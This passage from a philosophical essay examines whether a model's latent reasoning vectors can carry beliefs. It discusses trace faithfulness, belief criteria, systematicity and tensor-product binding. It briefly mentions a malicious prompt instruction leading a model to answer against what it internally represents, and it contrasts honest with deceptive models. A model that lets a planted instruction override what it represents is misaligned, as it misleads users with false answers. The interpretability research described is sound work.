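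They also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy barely fell, whereas it dropped quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. This is good evidence that the model can do without much of a finished trace. But as evidence about how the model wrote the trace, it has the same weakness. Once a model has written "Rex is a blicket", someone can delete "Rex is a wug" without affecting the answer, even if the model used that line to derive "Rex is a blicket".

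Training on shortened traces avoids this problem, because the model then has to produce the shorter trace itself. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way kept its 88% accuracy on MATH while its traces fell from 732 tokens to 488, so at least a third of the original writing was unnecessary. (The 66% in the paper seems to be the share that was left.)

Zhao and colleagues also made some idle lines affect the answer. In some runs, a trace contained an error followed by a correct check, but the model still gave the wrong answer. By adding a particular vector to the hidden states at the check, without changing the words, they corrected the answer in up to about half of those cases. A line's effect therefore depends on how the hidden states incorporate it, and a reader can't tell from the trace whether they did.

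### Right answers with faulty working

Puduppully and colleagues also found that even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid derivation but still reached the right answer. The derivation was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, the longest it had trained on, and for 31.6% on problems with 23. In slightly more than half of the invalid traces on the 23-operation problems, the arithmetic was right, and the checking program found the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem.

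Many of the faults are compatible with the model having used the written steps to reach those answers. The checker flags a step that uses the wrong quantity, even when the right one has the same value. In one illustration, two quantities both equal 21, and a step that uses the wrong one still gets the right total. A later step that uses that total is relying on a written result that happens to be correct. Other right answers may be luck, because all the arithmetic is modulo 23 and there are only 23 possible answers.

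Puduppully and colleagues draw a narrow conclusion. They say they didn't measure whether the traces match the computation behind the answers, and that correct traces clearly helped on long problems. A faulty derivation can still have produced the answer, just as people reach true conclusions from muddled arguments. A sentence can carry a belief that is false or unjustified.

### Vehicles a model could do without

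Filler closes little of the gap between answering at once and reasoning in words. In Greenblatt's tests, filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, while written reasoning raised it to 91%. Ten times as much filler didn't help further. Pfau and colleagues explain filler's limits in terms of depth. Dots give the model more positions to compute in parallel, but they don't carry results from the last layer back to the first, as written words do. Tasks with enough dependent steps still need results carried back this way, although the measured limit on what models can do without writing has been rising.

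This argument supports feeding something back into the model, but it doesn't have to be a sentence. Like a sentence, a latent thought varies with earlier results and enters at the first layer. Coconut's vectors could therefore carry those results back to the first layer, which filler dots can't do, and they did better than pause tokens on GSM8K.

A model may still use what it writes on shorter problems that it could solve without writing. Someone who knows a phone number by heart might read it off a note anyway, and a mistake on the note will then lead to a wrong call. Brauer and colleagues observed something similar in DeepSeek V3. They gave it the same systems of equations under three conditions and tracked where the intermediate values became readable. With no filler, all the values appeared at the answer position, the early ones in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers. With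 25 filler dots, the values were spread over the dots in the same order. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before it wrote that value down.

The logit lens is bound to find a word just before the model writes it, so the more telling result is how differently the values were spread across the three conditions. If the model always worked everything out internally before writing, the written condition should have looked more like the other two, with later values readable well before their turn. Instead, the model seems to have worked them out as it wrote.

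Researchers can run these tests only on models whose weights and full traces are available. The essay in Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw traces, and the researchers it quotes agree that findings from smaller open models may not carry over to the newest products. The share of idle steps in those products could be higher or lower.

The evidence so far largely supports the claim that reasoning doesn't need English sentences and that models write them because of their vocabulary and training. The claim that readers supply the meaning is possible in principle but has little support, since traces help most when they are relevant and still help when reworded. The claim that written steps contribute nothing to the answer is true of many individual steps, especially on problems that are easy for the model, but not of traces in general.

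The by-product view is therefore too strong for models that reason in text, but its better-supported part, that the English form was incidental, matters most for Coconut. If that is right, a latent thought could be the vehicle of a belief without looking like a sentence. It would still need to have the right content and affect what the model does next. Being able to read a 74 at a row of dots isn't enough, because a number by itself isn't a claim that something is true.

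## The view that belief needs no sentence-like vehicle

A map can be wrong about where a town is, although it contains no sentences. Perhaps a hidden state could be wrong about Rex in a similar way. Philosophers who think that belief can do without sentences hold one of two views. Some accept that a belief is an inner state that can be true or false, but think it can have any format that works. Others think a belief is a pattern in what a system does or would do, so the format of its inner states hardly matters. When studying Coconut, someone who holds the first view would look mainly at its latent thoughts, while someone who holds the second would look mainly at its answers.

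### Beliefs in another format

Chalmers defends the first view as part of propositional interpretability, a project that aims to explain AI systems by working out what they take to be true and what they are trying to bring about. The project's "generalized" propositional attitudes can go beyond familiar ones such as belief and desire, and their contents don't have to be structured like sentences. A mouse's map-like representation of places counts, and so does a bee's representation of its surroundings. Chalmers says explicitly that the project does not require a language of thought.

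If a sentence doesn't give a state's content, we need another way to describe it, and Chalmers suggests sets of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and a state's content is the set of worlds in which the state would be correct. Suppose the only facts are whether Rex is a dax, a wug, a zug, a blicket and a gorple. There are then $2^5 = 32$ possible worlds, and Rex is a wug in 16 of them. Any state with those 16 worlds as its content represents that Rex is a wug, whether the state is an English sentence, a map or a list of 768 numbers.

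But this description of content makes reasoning look too easy. Only two of the 32 worlds fit all four premises (they differ in whether Rex is a gorple), and Rex is a wug and a blicket in both. A single state that combined all the premises would therefore already contain the conclusion, leaving the model nothing to work out. One answer is that a thinker starts with the premises in separate states. "Rex is a dax" leaves 16 worlds, and in half of them Rex isn't a wug. Adding "Every dax is a wug" leaves eight, and Rex is a wug in all of them. On this view, a latent thought could be the state that first combines those two premises.

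Some formats would make that step almost automatic. If someone draws the daxes as a circle inside the wugs, and the wugs as a circle inside the blickets, then putting Rex among the daxes also puts him among the blickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same advantage in maps, where moving a mountain changes its distance from everything else. It also notes that it is hard to leave things open on a map. For example, the premises don't settle whether every wug is a zug, but anyone adding the zugs to the drawing has to show it one way or the other, while someone writing sentences can leave it out.

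### What gives a vector its content

A vector is only a list of numbers, so something has to make it about Rex. According to Chalmers, most theories explain this by information, use, or both. The information a state carries depends on what it correlates with. For example, certain cells in the visual system represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such edges are present. Use concerns a state's effects. If strengthening a pattern makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats.

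Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the first of these as mutual information:

$$I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

$H(X)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose Rex is a wug in half of a large set of puzzles, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether Rex is a wug. If a feature of a latent thought matches the truth 90% of the time, both when Rex is a wug and when Rex isn't, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the feature carries about 0.53 bits of information.

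In a logic puzzle, the information a vector carries doesn't settle what it represents. If every dax is a wug and a zug, a vector that encodes only that Rex is a dax also correlates perfectly with Rex being a wug and with his being a zug. How the model uses the vector could narrow down the options. If researchers stopped later positions from drawing on "Every dax is a wug" and the model still reached "blicket" from the vector, the vector would have to contain more than the fact that Rex is a dax.

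Chalmers thinks that information works better for perception than for abstract concepts such as addition. He thinks use handles abstract concepts better but often fits several interpretations. Theorists therefore increasingly combine the two. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses an experiment that combined them using the board game Othello. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

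That result alone could be misleading, because the probe might have recovered the list of moves from the hidden states and learned to work out the board itself. So the researchers also edited the hidden states to change the colour of a square, and the model's predictions changed to moves that suited the altered board. This showed that the model was using the information the probe had found. The model had never seen a sentence that described a board, so it is a good example of content without sentences.

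### From concept to proposition to attitude

Even when a vector has content, it may not contain a belief, because the content may be only a concept. Chalmers distinguishes concepts from propositions, and propositions from attitudes towards them. A concept, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", isn't true or false. Researchers have become quite good at finding concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they found a pattern of activity that responds to mentions and pictures of the bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model kept talking about the bridge.

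Similarly, finding the concepts "Rex" and "wug" active in the same latent thought wouldn't show that the model represents Rex as a wug. The model would also need a way to link the two concepts, with Rex as the individual and wug as the kind.

The model could represent the whole proposition without believing it. The question "Is Rex a blicket or a gorple?" presents two propositions, and a model that compares them may have to represent both, including the one it rejects. Finding "Rex is a gorple" in the model's hidden states would then not be evidence that the model believes Rex is a gorple.

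Chalmers proposes, as a long-term goal, a "thought log" that would record attitudes as well as propositions. In his example, a chess program's log lists winning as a goal and includes a judgment, held with 80% confidence, that a certain move will win. A log for the Rex puzzle might list finding the right answer as a goal, "Rex is a gorple" as a supposition and "Rex is a wug" as a judgment. Only the judgment would be an occurrent belief. Current methods are far from producing such a log. Researchers can use probes to look for states that resemble belief, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals.

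### Four tests for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for deciding whether a representation in a language model is enough like a belief to be called one. They wrote about ordinary language models, so the right-hand column of this table applies their criteria to a latent thought.

| Criterion | General requirement | For the latent thought that Rex is a wug |
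|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly true where the model ought to know the answer. | Across many puzzles, it affirms that Rex is a wug when the premises imply this and denies it when they rule it out. |
| Coherence | It is consistent across negation, rewording and combination. | High confidence that Rex is a wug goes with low confidence that Rex isn't. |
| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects. | The method that works for Rex and wugs also works for other names and kinds. |
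| Use | The model relies on it as it would on a belief. | If researchers reverse it, "blicket" becomes less likely. |

None of these criteria refers to sentences, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. But a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. They tested probes that had judged common facts with over 80% accuracy on negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negations. The probes had evidently detected something that usually accompanies truth. In the Rex puzzle, "wug" is also a word on the path to the answer, so a fair test would include puzzles with the premise "No dax is a wug", where the word is just as prominent but the claim is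 false.

Coherence also covers combinations of claims. If a model is 90% confident that Rex is a wug and 90% confident that Rex is a zug, its confidence that Rex is both should be between 80% and 90%. Researchers can check this without knowing which claims are true, but the test is too weak to use alone, because other properties, such as being widely believed, may be about as consistent as being true.

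The uniformity requirement, that a model represent truth the same way across subjects, is partly for the researchers' benefit. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against uniformity, since the pattern that marks truth seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. They accept that a model with a different code for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. If Coconut's latent thoughts failed this test, it could still have beliefs, but they would be hard to find.

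Use is usually the hardest criterion to test, because behaviour depends on aims as well as beliefs. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but their outputs differ. Use is easier to test in the Rex puzzle, because the puzzle has only two possible answers and training rewarded the right one.

Another problem with applying the criteria to Coconut is that Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, but there is no sentence to mark while Coconut is producing latent thoughts. A researcher could add "Rex is a wug" to the prompt and see how the model marks it, but the model might form the belief only in response to that sentence. The researcher therefore has to probe the latent thought itself for the claim.

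Herrmann and Levinstein also acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require an inner representation of truth. Their reason for looking inside models is practical. Models offer less behaviour to study than people do, but researchers can inspect and change every number in them.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien called Rudolfo, who becomes an American tax lawyer and football fan. Rudolfo seems to believe that a field goal is worth three points, and people could say so without knowing what is inside his head. According to dispositionalists, having this belief consists in being disposed to behave in certain ways, such as agreeing with the statement, being surprised if it turns out to be false, drawing conclusions from it and relying on it when making plans.

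A standard objection is that one belief can lead to very different behaviour. People who believe it will rain may take an umbrella, or leave it at home if they like getting wet. Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson respond by attributing beliefs and desires together, choosing the combination that best explains a system's behaviour overall. For example, the answer "blicket" suggests that a model believes Rex is a blicket if it is trying to answer correctly, but that it believes Rex is not a blicket if it is trying to answer incorrectly.

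The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks of a belief as a stereotype, or cluster of typical dispositions, that a person can match more or less closely. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, explains that the main argument for this account is that it handles "in-between" cases well, where it isn't clear whether someone has the belief. An example would be a model that agreed that Rex is a wug but then chose "gorple" half the time. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes also include dispositions to have certain experiences, which a model may lack. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires these dispositions, and say they know of no argument by Schwitzgebel that an account with them explains belief better than a narrower one.

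These accounts were not designed for latent reasoning, but they imply fairly clearly that replacing written steps with vectors would remove a belief only if it changed what the model was disposed to do. Writing "Rex is a wug" is itself behaviour, so the replacement does change something, but the model could show the same belief by answering a question about wugs. Coconut also gave far more right answers on ProsQA than the model that wrote out its reasoning, so judged by their answers, Coconut has the better claim to believe what follows from the premises.

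It is harder to say when such a belief begins. If Coconut would agree that Rex is a wug as soon as it has read the premises, a dispositionalist might say it has the belief before its first latent thought. But being able to work something out isn't the same as believing it. Most people could work out that 17 times 24 is 408, but few believe it before doing the calculation. To exclude such cases, a dispositionalist has to count only the answers a system could give without further reasoning, and identifying those may require looking inside the system.

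The first view deals with this more easily because, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a representation's content can become active at a particular moment. On a behavioural account, there may be no fact about when the belief occurs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) develops such an account for the characters that chatbots play, treating their mental states as patterns that exist only when a conversation brings out the relevant dispositions. Coconut produces no text while it runs through its latent thoughts, so on this account a belief about Rex would belong to the whole exchange and not to any vector within it.

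### Whether looking inside is enough

Someone can think that behaviour is essential evidence of belief without thinking that belief consists of behaviour. Friedman and Duede's argument in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) is about evidence. They doubt that probes can distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, where accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer might accept that a client is innocent throughout a trial without believing it. Accepted claims also guide behaviour, occur across different subjects and have to fit together to some extent, so a state of acceptance could pass many of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests.

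This possibility is serious for the Rex puzzle. People who solve it don't believe that there is a dax called Rex. They accept the premises, and their conclusion about wugs, only for the sake of the puzzle. A model may be doing something similar. The question about vehicles would remain, since an accepted proposition needs a vehicle as much as a believed one does. But "belief" may be the wrong word for what the vehicle carries.

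Friedman and Duede say that beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. To test which a model has, researchers could tell it that the puzzle is over and then ask about Rex, or tell it that a wrong answer would now have serious consequences. This would work only with a model that can hold a conversation. The GPT-2 version of Coconut learned a single puzzle format, so it offers very few contexts to compare.

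They also give an example from neuroscience of what researchers can miss by starting with the mechanism. Some fish produce weak electric fields and use them to sense objects. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. When they watched the fish hunting, they realised that those signals came from other fish and that prey produced much more localised ones. Tests with localised signals then revealed a filtering mechanism they had overlooked. Similarly, researchers may need to know what a belief about Rex would lead a model to do before they can recognise that belief in its vectors.

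Goldstein and Levinstein hold that belief requires both inner representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representation. The models' inner states carry information about the world, affect the output, support ordinary patterns of reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent. These states are also produced by training, which is a selective process. But a system could meet all these conditions and still behave too erratically to have beliefs.

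The evidence about dispositions is mixed. Programs built on language models can now plan, write and test software, and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and goals. But the goals come from the user, and slightly rewording a question can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability possibly the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. One reply is that each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. This would suit the Rex puzzle, where the belief only has to last until the answer. Another reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied answers.

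They leave the question open, but they expect it to be easier to settle for those who think beliefs are inner representations, because researchers have complete access to a model's inner states. Friedman and Duede reject that inference. They think such access may be neither necessary nor sufficient, because researchers still have to know which behaviour would distinguish one attitude from another.

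### The thermostat objection

A thermostat has an inner state that tracks the temperature and switches on the heating. Chalmers says it plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. It also behaves as if it believed the room was cold. If this is enough for belief, showing that Coconut has beliefs wouldn't tell us much. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita makes this objection to interpretationism in particular, arguing that the view attributes too many mental states to artificial systems.

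Chalmers replies that a thermostat may have generalized attitudes without having beliefs in the ordinary sense. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he similarly describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that quasi-belief is defined the way interpretationists define belief, but without the claim that this is what belief really is. The notion of quasi-belief is enough for predicting what a model will do, but it doesn't settle whether the model believes anything. Chalmers thinks that question is partly verbal, because "belief" covers several related notions.

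Interpretationists can also reply that beliefs aren't the *best* explanation of a thermostat's behaviour, because anyone who knows that the switch closes below 70 degrees can predict everything it does. By the same test, if a simple rule, such as choosing whichever option appears in more premises, predicted Coconut's answers, including its mistakes, as well as attributing beliefs about wugs did, there would be no reason to attribute those beliefs to it.

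Yetman addresses the related worry that almost everything would count as a representation, since almost everything correlates with something, by requiring that the information be used. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but a person who uses the map to find a street doesn't rely on that information, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. This requirement rules out information that a probe can find in a latent thought but that the model never uses. It doesn't rule out the thermostat, whose sensor controls the heating, but Yetman doesn't claim that every representation is a belief.

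Another reply is that the thermostat is at the bottom of a scale. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to a degree, but they think language models meet them much more fully. The philosopher Fred Dretske took a similar view of bacteria that contain tiny magnets and follow them away from oxygen, which is poisonous to them. The magnets represent the direction of safer water, but Dretske held that belief requires many such systems working together, partly shaped by learning. He considered the exact number a matter of terminology. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, a thermostat does well on accuracy and use but badly on the rest, because it can't combine the temperature with any other claim and covers only one subject.

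In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) question whether having beliefs ever required much. People say dogs have beliefs without assuming those beliefs are just like human ones. Grzankowski and colleagues think it is reasonable to treat language models the same way, unless there is evidence against it, while being much more cautious about consciousness. A single failure isn't decisive evidence against belief. For instance, models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters.

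Their argument is about chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can discuss almost anything. A version of Coconut that only ever answers "blicket" or "gorple" is closer to the thermostat, and a latent thought that only favoured one of those words would be a belief in a very thin sense. If the thought represents that Rex is a wug, the model should also be able to use it to reach other conclusions, such as that Rex is shy, given the premise that every wug is shy.

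## Whether a vector can have the structure of a proposition

"Ann trusts Bo" and "Bo trusts Ann" contain the same words but make different claims because the word order differs. A model that reasons in vectors needs some other way to distinguish the two claims, or it can't believe one without believing the other. Philosophers and cognitive scientists debated whether neural networks could make such distinctions long before large language models existed.

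### The argument from systematicity

The dispute began in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the project of explaining the mind with neural networks. Both sides agreed that minds contain representations but disagreed about whether the representation of a complex claim has to have parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence is that thought is systematic: anyone who can think that Ann trusts Bo can also think that Bo trusts Ann. They contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book. A traveller can memorise the phrase for "the doctor is looking for the waiter" without knowing how to say that the waiter is looking for the doctor. Native speakers can say both because they make sentences out of words. Someone who knows "Ann", "Bo", "trusts" and the pattern of name, verb, name can produce all four combinations, including "Ann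 trusts Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that thoughts must also have reusable parts, as the language of thought hypothesis holds.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system classical if its complex representations literally contain simpler ones and its processes respond to how those parts are arranged. For example, a machine might write "P" on a tape whenever "P and Q" appears there. Its rule depends on the longer expression containing the shorter one. A simple network can make the same inference with one unit that stands for "P and Q" and another that stands for "P", if activity in the first excites the second. But the first unit doesn't contain the second. The "and" appears only in the label a researcher gives the unit, and changing that label wouldn't affect the network.

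Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the thought that P and Q has a complex content whatever vehicle carries it, so both sides can accept that and still disagree about whether the vehicle has parts. Similarly, finding that a latent thought means that Ann trusts Bo wouldn't show that the vector is built like a sentence.

One obvious way to represent structure in a network is to use features such as "Ann as truster" and "Bo as trusted". These distinguish "Ann trusts Bo" from "Bo trusts Ann", but they fail when the network represents two claims at once. Suppose Ann trusts Bo and Cy fears Di. If the features record only who acts and who is acted on, they are the same as if Ann trusted Di and Cy feared Bo. More specific features, such as "trusted by Ann", would fix this, but the network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences.

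Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can run a classical system, just as a computer chip can. This leaves connectionists with a dilemma, because either their networks can't explain systematicity, or they explain it by implementing a language of thought and so offer no alternative to one. The second outcome would have been a defeat for connectionists in 1988. But if Coconut implemented a language of thought, a follower of Fodor could accept its latent thoughts as sentences written in vectors.

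A second argument in the paper applies less well to transformers. People can understand indefinitely many sentences, given enough time and paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a network's memory can't be expanded in this way because adding units changes its wiring. But a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a longer text or more latent thoughts give it more working space without rewiring, up to the length it can handle.

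### Binding names to roles

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990), part of work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, describes how vectors can encode structure. Addition alone doesn't do this. If Ann is the vector $(2, 1)$ and Bo is $(1, 3)$, their sum is $(3, 4)$ in either order, so it shows who is involved but not whether Ann trusts Bo or Bo trusts Ann.

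Smolensky's solution is to give each role a vector as well, and to bind a name to a role by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. The result is their tensor product, written $\otimes$. Let the truster role be $(1, 0)$ and the trusted role $(0, 1)$. Then "Ann trusts Bo" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\otimes(2,1)+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes(1,3)=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

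"Bo trusts Ann" has the same rows in the opposite order, $(1, 3)$ above $(2, 1)$, so the two claims now have different grids. We can find who does the trusting by multiplying each row by the matching number in the truster role and adding the results. For "Ann trusts Bo", that gives $1\times(2,1)+0\times(1,3)=(2,1)$, which is Ann. The trusted role gives $0\times(2,1)+1\times(1,3)=(1,3)$, which is Bo. The grid is only a convenient layout, and the same four numbers could be written as the vector $(2, 1, 1, 3)$.

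The example leaves out the verb to keep the numbers small. Guarini (1996) includes it in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, giving "Jack loves Jill" three roles, for subject, verb and object. The network can also work backwards, returning the subject role when given the vector for Jack.

With the roles $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each name simply has its own storage slot. Smolensky wanted a more thoroughly distributed code, in which every number can help to represent every part. For that, let the truster role be $(1, 1)$ and the trusted role $(1, -1)$. The two claims become

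$$\text{Ann trusts Bo}=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\1&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{Bo trusts Ann}=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither $(2, 1)$ nor $(1, 3)$ appears in either grid. The top row is the sum of the names, which is the same for both claims, and the bottom row is the truster minus the trusted. We can still recover the names, since in the first grid half the sum of the rows is $(2, 1)$, or Ann, and half their difference is $(1, 3)$, or Bo.

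Smolensky notes that recovery is exact only within the network's capacity. Beyond that capacity, the code gradually becomes less accurate. Role vectors of two numbers can keep two roles fully separate, but a third would interfere with them. The code also takes up a lot of room, since binding a role of $n$ numbers to a filler of $m$ numbers takes $n \times m$ numbers. GPT-2's hidden state of 768 numbers could hold 24 separate roles if each filler had 32 numbers. Binding a full hidden state to a role vector of the same length would take 589,824 numbers.

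### Whether the parts are really there

The best-known reply is Fodor and McLaughlin's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). It relies on a rule, quoted in Aydede's *Language of Thought*, that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if the first is present whenever the second is. For example, "Ann" is present whenever someone writes "Ann trusts Bo". Ann's vector is present in the grid with separate slots, so the reply doesn't apply to that version. But her vector is absent from the grid with rows $(3, 4)$ and $(1, -2)$. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that absent parts can't cause anything, so no process can be sensitive to them. They say such a vector can at most represent a structure without having one.

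However, a process can respond to who plays which role even when neither name appears. Changing the signs in the bottom row of "Ann trusts Bo" turns $(1, -2)$ into $(-1, 2)$, which gives "Bo trusts Ann" without the network having to extract either name. The same operation reverses the roles of any two people, including pairs the network has never processed together, because the bottom row is always the truster minus the trusted.

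Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, showed this in a trained network. One network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into 13 numbers each, with no separate slots for the words. A second network learned to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 of the 125 active sentences and tested it on the other 50. It got all 50 right, and did equally well from passive to active.

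If the second network had only memorised pairs, it would have done no better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen. Chalmers's result is therefore good evidence against the claim that only explicit parts can support such operations. It is weaker evidence about systematic thought in general, because the first network had already learned to encode all 250 sentences, including those in the test, and the second had practised on more than half of the possible combinations. Chalmers acknowledges that people don't need nearly as much practice.

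Fodor and McLaughlin have another objection, which applies whether or not the parts are present. They say that someone can wire a network to be systematic, but could equally well wire the same kind of network to link the thought that Ann trusts Bo to some unrelated thought. A theory of the mind, they argue, has to explain why systematicity is a law. Chalmers replies that a human brain could also be wired differently and lose its systematicity. He thinks the test should be whether systems that develop under normal conditions reliably turn out systematic, which nobody knew how to show for networks in 1993. Guarini answers that "connectionist architecture" is too broad a category to guarantee systematicity, but that a network built on tensor products does guarantee it. If such a network has vectors for Ann, Bo, trusting and the three roles, it can form every combination.

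For a language model, training takes the place of development. Coconut has no built-in tensor products, so it would have to learn any such structure in training. A systematic code would lower its training loss, but on a narrow set of puzzles a collection of special cases might lower it just as much.

A vector can also be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so Fodor and McLaughlin question what makes one division the right one. Guarini answers that the same problem arises for written sentences. Nothing in the marks on the page requires a reader to divide "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". In both cases, the correct division is the one that the system's processes use. In research on latent thoughts, this means that if a probe recovers Ann and Bo from a vector by a method that no later layer uses, it has found a possible division, but that may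 not be the one the model uses.

Aydede argues that the two sides disagree about how a language of thought is implemented. Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a language of thought by its combinatorial structure and by processes that respond to that structure, which leaves open whether the parts sit side by side or blend into one pattern. If Smolensky's vectors meet this definition, Aydede concludes, they are a new kind of language of thought. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* similarly criticizes Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but argues that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples. Fodor published another reply to Smolensky, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, in 1997.

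Aydede's position seems the most useful for the question about belief. A vector has to affect what the model does next to be the vehicle of the belief that Ann trusts Bo, and the four numbers in the grid can do that as a whole. Whether "Ann" is a separate cause inside the grid affects only how closely the vehicle resembles a written sentence. The name still makes a difference in one clear sense, because researchers could add a vector that replaces Ann with Cy, leaves Bo in place and changes the output to match.

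### Six marks of a language of thought

In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum make a new case for the language of thought, using research on perception, infants, animals and adults' quick judgments. They list six properties that could in principle occur separately but tend to occur together. The right-hand column below applies their list to vectors.

| Property | In "Ann trusts Bo" | In a vector code |
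|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | "Cy" can replace "Ann" while everything else stays the same. | Present if each name has its own slot. In a distributed code, the names are recoverable but not separately present. |
| Role-filler independence | "Ann" is the same item whether she trusts or is trusted. | Present in Smolensky's code, which uses one vector for Ann in every role, but not in features like "Ann as truster". |
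| Predicate-argument structure | "Trusts" applies to Ann and Bo. | Possible with a further role for the relation. |
| Logical operators | "Not" turns it into the claim that Ann doesn't trust Bo. | A vector for "not" is easy to add, but later layers must also treat it as negation. |
| Inferential promiscuity | The claim can feed into many different inferences. | Depends on what the rest of the network can do with the vector. |
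| Abstract content | Trust has no particular look or sound. | Possible, since nothing about vectors limits them to appearances. |

Of the items on the list, only discrete constituents pose a problem for vectors as such, and only in a distributed code. Binding achieves little by itself. A network could bind Ann and Bo to the right roles and still be unable to deny that Ann trusts Bo, or to infer from "Ann trusts Bo" that somebody trusts Bo.

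### How language models keep track of pairs

Ordinary transformers do well on one kind of systematicity, which is putting known words into known structures in new combinations. Researchers test for systematicity with artificial languages in which, for example, a word appears only as a subject during training and then as an object in the test. Millière and Buckner report that transformers are almost perfectly accurate when only the combination is new, but fail almost completely when the structure itself is new, such as a phrase nested more deeply than in training. Later work traced part of this failure to accidental patterns in the test's notation, and the models improved once researchers removed these patterns from the training data.

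Lake and Baroni went further in 2023 by training a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, so that it had to work out each language's rules from a few examples. The transformer matched people's accuracy and made some of the same mistakes. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations and couldn't repeat an action more times than it had in training. Millière and Buckner note that people aren't perfectly systematic either, so how much these failures matter depends on whether the standard is a perfect symbol system or a human being.

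Results like these show what a model can do, but not how it represents who goes with what. In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt found that when a language model processes a text in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, it marks each pair with a shared tag, which they called a binding ID. The model adds one tag vector to the hidden states for "Greg" and "nurse" and a different one to those for "Laura" and "physicist". These vectors use a limited set of directions within the hidden state, called the binding subspace. The model can then find Greg's job by looking for the one whose tag matches his.

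In 2024, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used the binding subspace to build propositional probes. These use ordinary probes to pick out names and attributes, then use the subspace to match them, producing a set of claims such as "Greg works as a nurse". The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences with a fixed list of possible attributes, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

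The claims recovered by the probes tended to stay true to the text even when the model answered wrongly, for example because of a gender stereotype or a malicious instruction in the prompt. This goes further than finding that "Greg" and "nurse" are both active, which Chalmers warned in 2025 is not enough to establish what a system represents. But it is awkward evidence for belief, because if the model represents Greg as a nurse and answers that he is a physicist, the representation isn't guiding the answer as a belief normally would. The model may believe the claim while something else controls its output, or it may merely keep a record of what the text states.

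Later research has studied the internal mechanisms of small transformers trained on artificial tasks. Millière and Buckner describe one that learned to track the values of variables by using parts of its vectors like addressable memory. In another, some components pass along the positions of items while others fetch the items. They conclude that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with hidden compositional structure. Researchers still disagree about whether this amounts to a language of thought, for much the same reasons as in 1990.

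### From many positions to one latent thought

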